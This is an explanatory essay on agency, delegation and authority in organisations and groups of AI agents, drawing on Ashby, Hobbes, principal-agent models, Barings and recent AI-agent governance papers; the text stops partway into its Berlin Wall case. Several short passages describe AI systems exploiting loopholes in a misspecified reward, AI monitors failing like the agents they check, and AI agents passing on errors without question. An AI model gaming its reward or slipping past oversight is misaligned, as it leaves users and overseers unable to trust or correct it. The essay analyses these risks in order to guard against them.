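# Where agency lies when organisations and groups of AI agents act: delegation, authority and collective behaviour

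## Agency, influence and control

Organisations, crowds and groups of AI agents bring about things that no member could alone, and it is often hard to say who did them. Philosophers of action, economists who study firms, lawyers who must decide whom to sue and, more recently, researchers who build systems of many AI agents have all worked on this problem. They disagree about the answer and use the words "agent" and "control" in different senses.

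Suppose a clerk works the night shift in a county emergency office. If she presses the button on her desk, an evacuation order goes out to one of the county's 16 districts. Which district depends on a plan that other people drew up months ago and that she has never seen. One night she presses the button, and by morning a district is empty. She caused the evacuation, since it very probably would not have happened without her, but she did not control it, because she had no say in who had to leave. Whether she should answer for it is a separate question that depends on what she knew, what her job required of her and who arranged the office so that one press was enough.

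Real emergencies show the same gaps. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *Hawaii Worker Sent False Missile Alert Thinking It Was Real*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News, reports that federal regulators concluded that the employee believed the attack was real because of a mistake in how a drill began, and that no rule required a second person to check. The Gazette reported that the message went uncorrected for 38 minutes. The agency's top two officials, neither of whom had sent the message, then resigned (DW, *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, 2018).

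Los Angeles County had a different failure in January 2025. The county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025) reports that an evacuation warning meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills went to nearly 10 million people. Insurance Journal (2025), citing a later congressional inquiry, reported that officials had coded the area correctly but the location never reached the federal alert channel, perhaps because of a network disruption. The Long Beach Post (2025) reported that the software firm did not tell the county that the map outline was missing, and a second erroneous message went out the next day.

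### What counts as an agent

The philosopher Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives a minimal definition of an agent as a system that represents how its surroundings are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on them in light of both. A state counts as a representation or a goal because of its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. People, cats and bats qualify, and robots can. Pettit, who developed this account with List, adds to the first condition that a robot pursuing a goal across changing scenes has to register what is particular to each scene and change its behaviour accordingly.

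Even a thermostat just about qualifies as an agent, because it has a reading, a target and a switch. List accepts this but gives it little weight, since a mechanical explanation of the thermostat is simpler and leaves nothing out. His reasoning also suggests a rough test for harder cases: talk of beliefs and goals should explain something that a simpler description would miss. The shoppers in a supermarket at a given moment don't qualify as a group agent, because they have no structure that could hold a common belief or goal. List thinks that firms and courts can qualify, but this needs a separate argument.

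Some theorists require far more of an agent than List does. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the enactivist school, which ties agency to the organisation of living things. In its best-known formulation, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, live by norms set by its own survival, and actively regulate its exchange with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros, whom Fourie cites, apply these conditions and conclude that current large language models are not agents. Accepting that conclusion settles many of the questions about AI groups without examining any particular case. List's weaker requirements leave those questions open, but they also mean that calling something an agent tells us little about it.

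It helps to ask how much agency a thing has. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy. A sponge larva scores low on this profile. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust is in roughly the same class.

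The clerk has all seven capacities, but we can call her a weak agent because she can foresee and steer little of what her acts set off. Weakness in this sense depends on an agent's position, so she may no longer be weak when she goes home. The thermostat is her opposite. It is a very crude agent, if it is one at all, but it has almost complete control over the one thing it acts on.

### Responsibility and legal personhood

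A cat that knocks over a vase is an agent on List's earlier definition, but we don't hold it morally responsible, because moral responsibility requires more than agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) sets out three conditions for free will, which many philosophers treat as a precondition of responsibility. The first is agency itself, the second is having alternatives to choose from, and the third, which he calls causal control, is that the agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A person who plans a crime meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who hurts someone.

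The second condition, that the agent must have alternatives, is disputed. Daniel Dennett, whose work List builds on, pointed to Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other when the Church asked him to recant. We still credit Luther with acting freely, so perhaps alternatives are unnecessary. List replies that Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to abandon his values. A clerk with standing orders to press a button whenever a certain telephone rings is in a similar position. She may feel that she had no choice, but on List's reading she had an unpleasant one.

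The clerk therefore meets List's conditions with respect to the press. But List's causal control covers only the link between her decision and her finger, not the link between her finger and the empty district. Much of the difficulty with collective harms arises in that second link, and in some cases it may be that no individual meets the conditions of responsibility for the result.

Legal personhood is a status that lets its holder bear rights and duties. Fourie separates it from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn child has legal personhood but not legal agency, while a corporation has both, since it owns property, makes contracts and can sue in its own name. Courts can treat a corporation this way without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. For the same reason, finding that an AI system is an agent in List's sense would not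 change its legal standing.

### Influence

How much did the clerk's choice matter? Call her influence over an outcome the largest difference that her choice makes to the outcome's probability:

influence = the highest value of P(outcome | do(act)) − the lowest value of P(outcome | do(act)), across the acts open to her.

P(outcome | do(act)) is the probability of the outcome if someone intervenes to make the act happen and leaves everything that does not depend on the act as it was. Suppose the chance of an evacuation is 0.90 if the clerk presses the button, because the system sometimes fails, and 0.01 if the clerk does not, because another office may order one. The clerk's influence over the evacuation is then 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89.

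The word "do" matters because an action can be correlated with an outcome without influencing it. Imagine that the wire behind the button is cut. Fires break out on 2% of nights, the clerk presses on exactly those nights, and another office orders an evacuation at half of the fires. The log will show evacuations on half of the nights when she pressed and on none of the others, a difference of 0.5. Yet if we made her press or refrain at random, the chance of an evacuation would be 0.01 either way (half of 2%). Her influence is therefore zero, and the difference in the log arises because the fires led to both the presses and the evacuations.

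Influence also depends on how other people behave. Suppose the button works, but a supervisor must confirm every press and turns down half of them regardless of the circumstances. The chance of an evacuation after a press is now half of 0.90 plus half of 0.01, or 0.455, so the clerk's influence falls to 0.445 even though nothing about her has changed. Hawaii's agency had no such supervisor.

The influences of different people need not add up to one. Suppose a technician can cut the power to the button, so that pressing it would have no effect. On a night when the clerk presses it, the technician's choice moves the probability between 0.90 and 0.01, so his influence is 0.89, the same as the clerk's. A high figure shows that someone's choice mattered, but it isn't enough to identify one person as the author of the result.

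### Control

Control is the ability to select which of several outcomes occurs and to keep to that outcome when circumstances change; having a large effect is not enough. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) illustrated both abilities with a game. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row in a table of letters. Player R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

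| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

To get *a* every time, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can force *b* or *c* just as easily, so it has complete control. In another of Ashby's tables, R can always secure *a* but not always *b*, so it can protect one result well but has much less choice between results.

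Ashby then asked how far R can reduce the number of different outcomes. If no column of a table contains the same outcome twice, R must choose a different column each time to get the same outcome in different rows. With 3 columns, R can therefore get the same outcome in at most 3 rows, so a table with 9 rows will produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. The general result, called the law of requisite variety, is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of R's moves, when variety is measured in bits (the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one possibility).

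Picking one of the county's 16 districts takes 4 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and the clerk's single yes-or-no choice supplies at most 1 of them. Even if engineers rewired the button so that pressing it evacuated one district and not pressing it evacuated another, she could evacuate the right district for only 2 of the 16 possible fires, assuming a fire is equally likely in each district. As things stand, she contributes nothing to the choice of district, because the planners fixed it in the plan. Unlike her, they have no influence over whether an evacuation happens tonight, but they have a great deal over who has to leave if it does.

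More buttons would not be enough. Give the clerk 16 of them, one for each district, and tell her nothing about the fire, and she will still be right only once in 16 attempts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit of this kind. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which for 16 equally likely states is 4 bits. Their theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

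The entropy reduction that a controller can achieve by observing a system is at most the largest reduction it could achieve without observing, plus the information, in bits, that the controller C has gathered about the state X. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction. In the simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it without knowing the state doesn't reduce the entropy, but a controller that knows the state can put the system in 0 every time. If a colleague tells our clerk which half of the county is burning, she gains one bit, and her chance of naming the right district rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8.

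Both limits have a loophole. Some actions bring order without any knowledge, which the blind term in the theorem allows for. A button that emptied the whole county would clear the burning district wherever it was, but with enormous disruption for everyone else. Heylighen and Joslyn make a related point about Ashby in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*: passive buffering can absorb disturbances that the regulator never responds to. Their example is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. So the popular version of the law, that a controller must always match the variety of what it faces, is too strong. Low entropy is also only a prerequisite of control, as Touchette and Lloyd say themselves. An office that reliably emptied the wrong district would achieve low entropy without helping the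 people near the fire.

These are working definitions of influence, control and weak agent, and other writers define the terms differently. List, for example, limits causal control to the agent's own actions. The mathematics also has a gap that matters for the study of groups, because Touchette and Lloyd left systems of many interacting components to future work in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

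### How a weak agent's act grows

Ashby concluded from his law that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, though commonly described as total control, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He conceded that this still had to be tested. The claim is plausible if it refers to one man's unaided capacity, but it makes Hitler's enormous influence harder to explain. Whatever exceeded that capacity had to come from other people, who observed, chose and corrected on his behalf.

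The clerk's press also needs others to carry it further, which happens mainly in three ways. In delegation, someone acts on her behalf and fills in what she left open. In a hierarchy, rules and ranks turn her signal into an order that other people carry out. In swarm dynamics, others react to what she did and then to one another, with nobody directing the whole. In each case, the result may be far larger than anything she could foresee or control, and others will have made most of the choices that shaped it, which raises the question of whose act it was.

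## Delegation: acting through someone else

Suppose the night clerk, instead of pressing her button, radios a fire captain parked on a ridge and asks him to evacuate whichever district is in danger. The right people will probably leave, because the captain can see the fire and she can't.

The captain is her delegate, someone who acts on another's behalf, and she is his principal. Economists and lawyers call the delegate an "agent", but that word has a wider meaning in this report. By making the call she gave him a task. She also gave him discretion, because he picks the district and the roads, and perhaps the power to bind her office, so that his order to a householder counts as the county's. A delegate can have some of these without the others. A courier with a sealed letter, for example, has a task but little discretion or power to bind the sender. A lawyer with a power of attorney can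 sell a client's house to a buyer the client has never met.

The principal still does not know what the agent is doing. The clerk may learn only in the morning which district the captain cleared, or that the captain misjudged the wind and cleared the wrong one.

### Author and actor

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes (1651) took his terms for delegation from the stage. An actor speaks and acts for an author, who owns the words and actions. Authority, for Hobbes, is the right to do an act, and the actor has it by commission from whoever first held it. An agreement the actor makes within his commission binds the author as if the author had made it in person, and does not bind the actor.

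The commission also limits what the author is responsible for, so anyone who makes an agreement with an actor without checking what the actor is authorised to agree to does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

This settles who owns the act, but not how one person's movements can count as another person's act. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, answers with the example of a spokesperson whom a group appoints to deliver a message. Her words commit the group only if it has appointed her and the audience accepts what she says in that role as the group's announcement. The members who appointed her helped to make the announcement, and she only took the last step. Ludwig concludes that individuals and their arrangements are enough to explain the case, and he extends this view to institutions in general.

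Most delegates decide more than what words to use. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney over his investments. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as having bought them, and he is intentionally managing his money through her, but he did not intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, the clerk meant to clear the district in danger, and did so through the captain, but did not mean to clear district 9. The gap between what the principal intends and what is done on their behalf grows when delegates appoint delegates of their own, which Ludwig allows as long as the original authorisation covers it.

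Acting in someone's name does not by itself make that person the author of the act. A court may appoint a guardian to manage a child's property, and the guardian may sell the child's house even though the child never authorised anyone. Hobbes thought a guardian could represent a child, but that the child was not the author of the guardian's acts until it was old enough to judge them reasonable. Ludwig agrees, and points out that we do not say the child sold the house.

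Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, sets tighter limits on authorisation. The principal can transfer only a power she has, and the delegate must act within it. I cannot authorise an estate agent to sell my neighbour's house. Likewise, a man who orders a killing has not killed by proxy, because he had no right to kill that he could transfer. Garcia-Godinez compares a mafia boss "authorising" a hit to buying a country in a board game, which gives the player no claim to the country once the game is over.

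Garcia-Godinez and Hobbes disagree about who answers for a wrong. Hobbes held that if someone has bound himself to obey, and his author commands something against the law of nature (the basic moral rules that reason can discover), then the author alone breaks that law. Garcia-Godinez considers an owner and an estate agent who sell a house that both know to be defective. He blames both, because the sale needed an intentional contribution from each. His answer is easier to accept, and it implies that in every later case, delegating adds someone who may have to answer for the result without removing anyone.

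Courts protect outsiders more than Hobbes did, because they recognise apparent authority as well as actual authority. A delegate has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. She has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that she may act for the principal. Suppose a café owner lets his manager order supplies for years and then privately tells her to spend no more than £500 at a time. A supplier who accepts her £2,000 order in good faith can usually hold the owner to it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman as saying that a principal is not liable for acts that go beyond both kinds of authority.

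### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists analyse delegation in terms of what the principal doesn't know. As Kolt explains, a job candidate knows more about her own abilities than the employer does (hidden information). Once she has done the work, the employer may be unable to tell whether she did it well (hidden action). Watching the delegate costs money, and performance figures can mislead. A deeper problem is that people often delegate when they lack the skill to do the job themselves, so they also lack the skill to judge it.

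A simple model illustrates how hidden information hurts a principal and what the principal can do about it. It draws on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's work on advice and on Bengt Holmström's and Wouter Dessein's work on delegation. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the delegate can see it. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right action. The delegate always wants an action 0.1 higher than the right one, perhaps because he is cautious and likes to clear a slightly larger area than the fire requires. Both of them know about this difference.

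If the principal decides alone, her best choice is 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could ask the delegate for advice and then decide herself. If she took him at his word, he would report 0.6 whenever the truth was 0.5, and since she knows this, she cannot take him at his word. He can still credibly tell her whether the number is low or high. Say he reports "low" below some threshold t and "high" above it. She responds with the midpoint of the range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". The threshold holds only if a delegate who sees exactly t is indifferent between the two responses, so the action he wants, t + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

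t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, which gives t = 0.3.

She therefore chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. More detailed advice would not be credible. With a bias of 0.1, each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, so three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but only 1 is available.

Or she could let him decide. He will overshoot by 0.1 every time, so her loss will be 0.1² = 0.010. She can reduce it slightly by forbidding any action above 0.9. The cap makes no difference when the right action is below 0.8. Above that, he has to stop at 0.9, which is on average closer to what she wants than the action he would have picked. Her average loss falls to 0.8 × 0.01 plus about 0.0007, or 0.0087, and no other cap does better.

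| Arrangement | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|
| She decides without information | 0.083 |
| She decides on his advice | 0.031 |
| He decides | 0.010 |
| He decides, but may not go above 0.9 | 0.0087 |

The principal therefore loses about three times as much by keeping the decision and asking for advice as she does by delegating it, because keeping it gives the delegate a reason to be vague about what he knows. This result holds only if the bias is small and she doesn't interfere with his choice. If she could see his choice and correct it, she would subtract 0.1, he would start adding more, and his choice would again serve only as advice. The distinction between formal and real authority in a hierarchy is about whether someone at the top can really give up the right to overrule.

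The model can be extended to delegates who delegate in turn, though the figures here are simple arithmetic on the same assumptions and not a published result. Suppose each person in a chain wants 0.1 more than the person who appointed them, and only the last one can see the right action and act on it. With two links, the action overshoots by 0.2 and the original principal loses 0.04. With three links, it overshoots by 0.3 and she loses 0.09, more than the 0.083 she would lose by guessing, even though nobody in the chain has departed from their own principal's wishes by more than 0.1. Asking the last delegate for advice would not help her either, because with a bias of 0.3 the second range would have to be at least 1.2 long.

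The chain does this badly because all the biases point the same way and nothing limits discretion. If each bias were instead as likely to be 0.1 too low as 0.1 too high, independently of the others, the expected loss would grow by only 0.01 per link, and it would take nine links to do worse than guessing. If the original cap of 0.9 binds everyone down the line, the three-link loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.063, and delegating is again better than guessing. A limit that binds every link helps much more in a long chain than in a short one.

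According to Kolt, the common law generally does not let a delegate appoint a further delegate unless he reasonably believes the principal agrees, or an emergency forces him to act and he cannot reach her. He remains responsible to the principal for what his appointee does. In Garcia-Godinez's account, a principal can similarly write the authorisation so that her proxy's proxy is her own proxy only in some cases, as people do with a limited power of attorney.

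### Barings

In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of the London bank Barings. Concealed losses began almost at once. According to a summary of the official inquiry read to the House of Lords, they stood at more than £20 million by the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later (Hansard, 1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts them at £827 million on 27 February 1995. The Dutch group ING then bought the bank for £1.

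Leeson had no authority for these trades. The Independent reported that he ran them through a secret account numbered 88888, while his superiors in London and Singapore thought he was one of their star traders. According to The Herald, he sent falsified reports to London and made false accounting entries. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) attributed the collapse to unauthorised trading by what appeared to be one man and to a failure of the most basic controls. One of those controls is to separate the front office, which makes the trades, from the back office, which records and settles them, but Leeson was in charge of both, according to Finance Train's *Barings Bank*.

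In the model, the cap on discretion holds, so a delegate who may not go above 0.9 stops at 0.9. Barings had similar limits on paper, but they failed because the trader they applied to also kept the books that would have shown him breaking them. This left the bank in a worse position than full delegation would have. A principal who delegates fully knows that the delegate is following his own judgement and can allow for it, whereas Barings believed that its limits were holding and that its trader was making money.

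Hidden action is only part of the explanation. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated the collapse for the Singapore government, found that Baring Securities, another company in the group, received daily details of the margin calls on the Singapore trades (demands for cash to cover losing positions). Risk.net reported this under the headline *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. If Lim and Tan were right, the principal's side had the information, but nobody there drew the conclusion from it. The model treats the principal as a single mind that uses whatever it learns, which doesn't describe a bank with several companies and, in the inquiry's words, "managerial confusion".

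Leeson did not control the losses either. In the model the delegate gets exactly the action he chooses, but a trader chooses only his positions, and their value depends on the market. The losses grew about tenfold in 1994 and then roughly fourfold in the first two months of 1995. Human Factors 101 adds that a quarter of them came on a single day, and that the total rose to £927 million once all the positions were closed. On the definitions given earlier, he had enormous influence over the bank's survival but little control over the outcome.

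Leeson also ran his own office and chose to hide what he was doing, so he was weak only in comparison with the effects of his trades. The government told the House of Commons that the inquiry had been unable to determine his motives or whether he acted alone (Hansard, 1995). Leeson declined to cooperate, and his solicitors called the conclusions inaccurate in various respects without giving details.

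Hobbes would have said that trades outside Leeson's commission were Leeson's own and not the bank's, but Barings still had to pay for them. The counterparties had dealt with the head of its Singapore office and could hardly have known his internal limits, a situation that apparent authority is meant to cover.

### When the delegate is an AI system

Kolt asks how much of this carries over to AI agents, which he defines as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He uses agency law and economics to identify where problems will arise, without claiming that AI agents are delegates in law. The standard American restatement of agency law treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies this with "at present".

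Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user does not say which platform to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of marketing are out of bounds. The common law requires a human delegate facing such gaps to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably and sometimes to ask. It also requires loyalty, so the principal need not list every way the delegate might exploit a loose instruction. Kolt thinks AI agents need some counterpart to both duties, but admits that specifying loyalty for a machine is, on some level, the AI alignment problem of building systems that reliably pursue the goals their users intend.

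The usual remedies work less well on AI agents. Employers align a delegate's interests with their own through bonuses and the threat of dismissal, which work because people care about money and their careers. An AI agent pursues whatever objective its developers gave it. Developers could build one that cares about its own bank balance, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out, this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also argues that much of the harm from AI agents comes from incompetence, which incentives do little to fix. The model supports this argument. An unbiased delegate who always misses the right action by 0.3, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, causes the principal a loss of 0.09, the same as the three-link chain, and a bonus would not make the delegate more accurate.

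AI agents are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale. Kolt, drawing on other legal scholars, adds that monitoring them is circular, because people would have to check the work of systems built to do better than people. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways, and people may become less careful once they believe the agents are being monitored. It is also unclear how to fine or shame an AI agent after the fact. Kolt would therefore put liability on the people who design, operate and use these systems.

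His case against incentives is strong if incentives mean pay. But developers do reward AI systems during training, and this can produce something like the model's bias. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that designers may specify a reward imperfectly and that a system may then score well by exploiting the loopholes. In the model's terms, the delegate would be off by 0.1 because somebody wrote down the wrong target. Caps are more promising than bonuses here, since a spending limit that the payment system enforces works even on a delegate with no interest in money. As Barings shows, though, the delegate must not be able to edit the record.

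Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on chains in which one AI agent passes part of a task to another, which passes part of it on again. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate will carry out without thinking about them. They argue that this zone is wide for current AI systems, which comply unless a request triggers a safety filter. If agent A slightly misstates what the user wanted, agent B will carry out the misstatement and agent C will carry out B's version of it, and none of the three will have seen a reason to refuse. In the model's chain, each delegate added a bias of its own, but here errors can be passed along even if the agents have no preferences.

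Differences in rank or ability can make this worse. In aviation and medicine, juniors have kept quiet about errors because the gap between them and their seniors was too large, and seniors have given vague instructions because they overestimated what the juniors knew. Because language models tend to go along with what they are told, Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problems between AI agents. They want delegates to recognise when a request is permissible but odd in context, and then to challenge it or ask a human. They also want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than for tasks like drafting an email.

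Kolt notes that a delegate who keeps asking for clarification uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. A sensible compromise is to save questions for decisions where a mistake would be permanent or hard to detect. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a principal can delegate a mathematical proof to a system she doesn't trust, because she can check the proof afterwards. She can't check open-ended research this way, so she needs either a trustworthy delegate or intensive supervision.

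### Many principals, many delegates

This section has so far considered each delegate alone. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study what happens when several principals each have a delegate and the delegates have to deal with one another. They distinguish failures of control, in which a delegate does not act as its own principal would want, from failures of cooperation, in which the delegates do badly together. Either can come from misalignment, where the parties want different things, or from a lack of capability.

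In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway (A) or the beachfront road (B). A car gets 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, but it loses 3 if both cars choose A and 2 if both choose B.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Assume each passenger wants exactly what their car wants, so that control is perfect. Each car does better on A whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 3 each. If the cars had split up, the passengers would have averaged 4. Neither car disobeyed or miscalculated. But the passenger sent along the beach would have got only 2, so to get the higher average, the passengers would need some way of taking turns or compensating the loser.

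The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two delegates are perfectly obedient and competent, the only stable outcome can leave their principals with almost nothing of what was at stake. Giving every user a perfectly loyal AI assistant would therefore not prevent such losses. Suppose, for example, that both principals get 0.99 if their delegates cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector's principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each delegate serves its own principal best by defecting, whatever the other does, so both principals end up with 0.01.

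Their main theorem puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average welfare can fall short of the best available. Leaving out the weights, it has this form:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment with their delegates + delegates' mistakes + failures to coordinate + a remainder.

The rest comes from how the delegates weigh different people's interests against one another. Suppose one assistant treats its user's mild preference for a morning meeting as urgent, while another correctly reports that its user has to collect a child from school. Both are aligned in the sense that they rank the options as their users do, but they may still agree on the morning because the first assistant overstated how much the time matters to its user. So even perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

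Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each, and varied each of their measures in turn while holding the others at 0.9 out of 1. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, presumably because it is easy to coordinate when there are few options. They found alignment much easier than capability to estimate from observed behaviour, since an observer who only sees delegates working together cannot tell how well each would have done alone.

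The games don't cover chains of delegation, since each principal has exactly one delegate and only the delegates act. AI agents that hire other AI agents while competing with rivals would combine the problems of chains and competition, and one of the paper's smaller results suggests why that could be dangerous. In some games, perfectly rational delegates would reach the ideal outcome, but arbitrarily small errors by each delegate can lead to an outcome close to the worst. Small errors do less harm in many other games, but a principal who sends a delegate into an unfamiliar market may not know which kind of game it is.

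## Authority: who decides in a hierarchy

Authority is a standing right to direct other people, and it saves an organisation from negotiating each task separately. When the clerk's office orders an evacuation, fire crews, police officers and bus drivers whom she has never met start work because her position carries this authority. She did not appoint the fire captain and cannot dismiss him, and none of these workers has an agreement with her like the one between a client and a lawyer.

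### Why people obey an office

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept commands as legitimate: tradition, devotion to an extraordinary person, and belief in enacted rules. Under the third, which he thought typical of modern states and firms, people owe obedience to an office rather than to the person who holds it, and only in matters that the rules assign to that office. A clerk whose office allows her to send out evacuation orders can't order residents to lend her money, and she can't order them to do anything once she leaves the job.

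If the clerk ran down a street shouting that everyone should leave, a few people might go, but the same words on the county's alert channel would get thousands to leave. Recipients rely on her office, so they don't have to judge her themselves. They assume that somebody has seen a fire, that buses are coming and that their neighbours are reading the same message. They trust a mistaken alert for the same reasons, which is why Hawaii's false missile alert was as frightening as a true one would have been.

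Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, that person has to understand the order, be able to carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. People don't weigh every order in this way, because many fall within the "zone of indifference" that Tomašev and colleagues later applied to AI systems. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) quote Herbert Simon's more formal version of the idea, in which a worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions from a limited set, the "area of acceptance".

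Weber's and Barnard's accounts usually agree, since most people accept the orders that the rules entitle an official to give. They differ when someone ignores a valid order. On Weber's account, the official still has the right to command, but on Barnard's, that order had no authority.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. Weber had already noticed that officials who own none of an organisation's equipment can have a great deal of control over how it runs. Aghion and Tirole explain such control by differences in what people know.

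In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one project. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be disastrous, so neither will pick blindly. Each can work to find out which projects are good. If the superior finds out, she chooses her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it is better for her on average than doing nothing. Suppose she finds out with probability 0.2 and he does with probability 0.6, independently of each other.

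| Who knows | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The superior (whether or not he does) | 0.20 | Her choice |
| Only the subordinate | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | His proposal |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Nothing |

She can overrule him every time, and he still decides more than twice as often as she does.

She could try to change this by supervising more closely, but then he would have less reason to learn anything. His knowledge makes a difference only when she has none, so he increases his effort up to the point where

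(1 − E) × b = the cost to him of a little more effort,

where E is the probability that she finds out and b is what his favourite project is worth to him. To put numbers on this, assume his costs rise with the square of his effort, in such a way that his best probability of finding out is 0.75 × (1 − E). This gives 0.6 when E is 0.2. If she doubles E to 0.4, his probability falls to 0.45. She now decides in 40% of cases and he decides in 27%, but nothing happens in 33%, slightly more often than before.

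Whether the extra supervision is worthwhile depends on how closely their interests match. If his favourite project gives her on average half as much as her own would, her expected benefit rises from 0.44 to 0.535 of the maximum. If his favourite gives her 90% as much, it rises only from 0.632 to 0.643, and she still has to subtract the value of her time.

Checking on people doesn't always discourage them. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling from the firm or cheating on taxes. In those cases, closer checks make people behave better. Leeson's hidden account at Barings was such a case, and the bank had no useful initiative to protect by leaving it alone.

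A superior who wants initiative can promise not to interfere, but the promise is hard to believe while she keeps the right to overrule. She can make it credible by giving up formal authority, but she must then accept her subordinate's choice whenever he is informed. In the example, if she still finds out with probability 0.2 and her favourite project is worth half as much to him as his own, his probability of finding out rises from 0.6 to 0.675. Aghion and Tirole also describe less drastic ways in which subordinates gain real authority. The superior may have too many subordinates to supervise, too little time before a decision is due, or a reputation for not intervening in minor matters. They argue that, in a sense, the best-designed organisations always overload the people at the top.

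A superior's right to overrule also affects what her subordinate reveals. In the model, he shares information that would make her own investigation easier only if her favourite project is worth enough to him relative to his own. The threshold is his probability of finding out for himself. If that probability is 0.6, he keeps quiet when her favourite is worth less than 60% as much to him as his own.

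### Control loss

Most hierarchies have more than two ranks, and part of an order can get lost at each one. The economist Oliver Williamson called this control loss and used it in 1967 to explain why firms don't grow without limit. If each layer transmits 90% of what the layer above intended, two layers transmit 81% and six transmit 0.9⁶, or 53%. Adding a layer lets a leader command more people, but those people do less of what the leader wants. Control loss can result from misunderstanding alone, unlike the overshooting in a chain of biased delegates.

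The 90% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out ways of repairing the damage, such as a director walking through the factory or an auditor reporting straight to the board. A departure from the director's intentions also isn't always a loss. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate often departs from them because he knows something she doesn't.

In Project Sid, a simulated society of AI agents, small failures in the hierarchy could grow. Digital Humanity's *What is Project Sid?*, written by the project's makers, describes a scenario in which a queen asks her managers for an iron pickaxe and the managers pass the job to workers. It reports that if one agent fails to communicate, the others' actions drift further and further from the original goal. This is worse than in Williamson's calculation, where a garbled order still gets part of the job done.

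### The opening of the Berlin Wall

On 9 November 1989 East Germany's leaders adopted new travel rules. According to Chronik der Wende, the rules dropped the special conditions for private travel, but people would still have to apply to the police. The leadership planned to announce the rules the next day. At 6:53 that evening, near the end of a press conference, an Italian journalist asked about travel, and Günter Schabowski, a member of the ruling Politburo, read out the briefing. Asked when the rules would take effect, he replied that as far as he knew it was "immediate, without delay".

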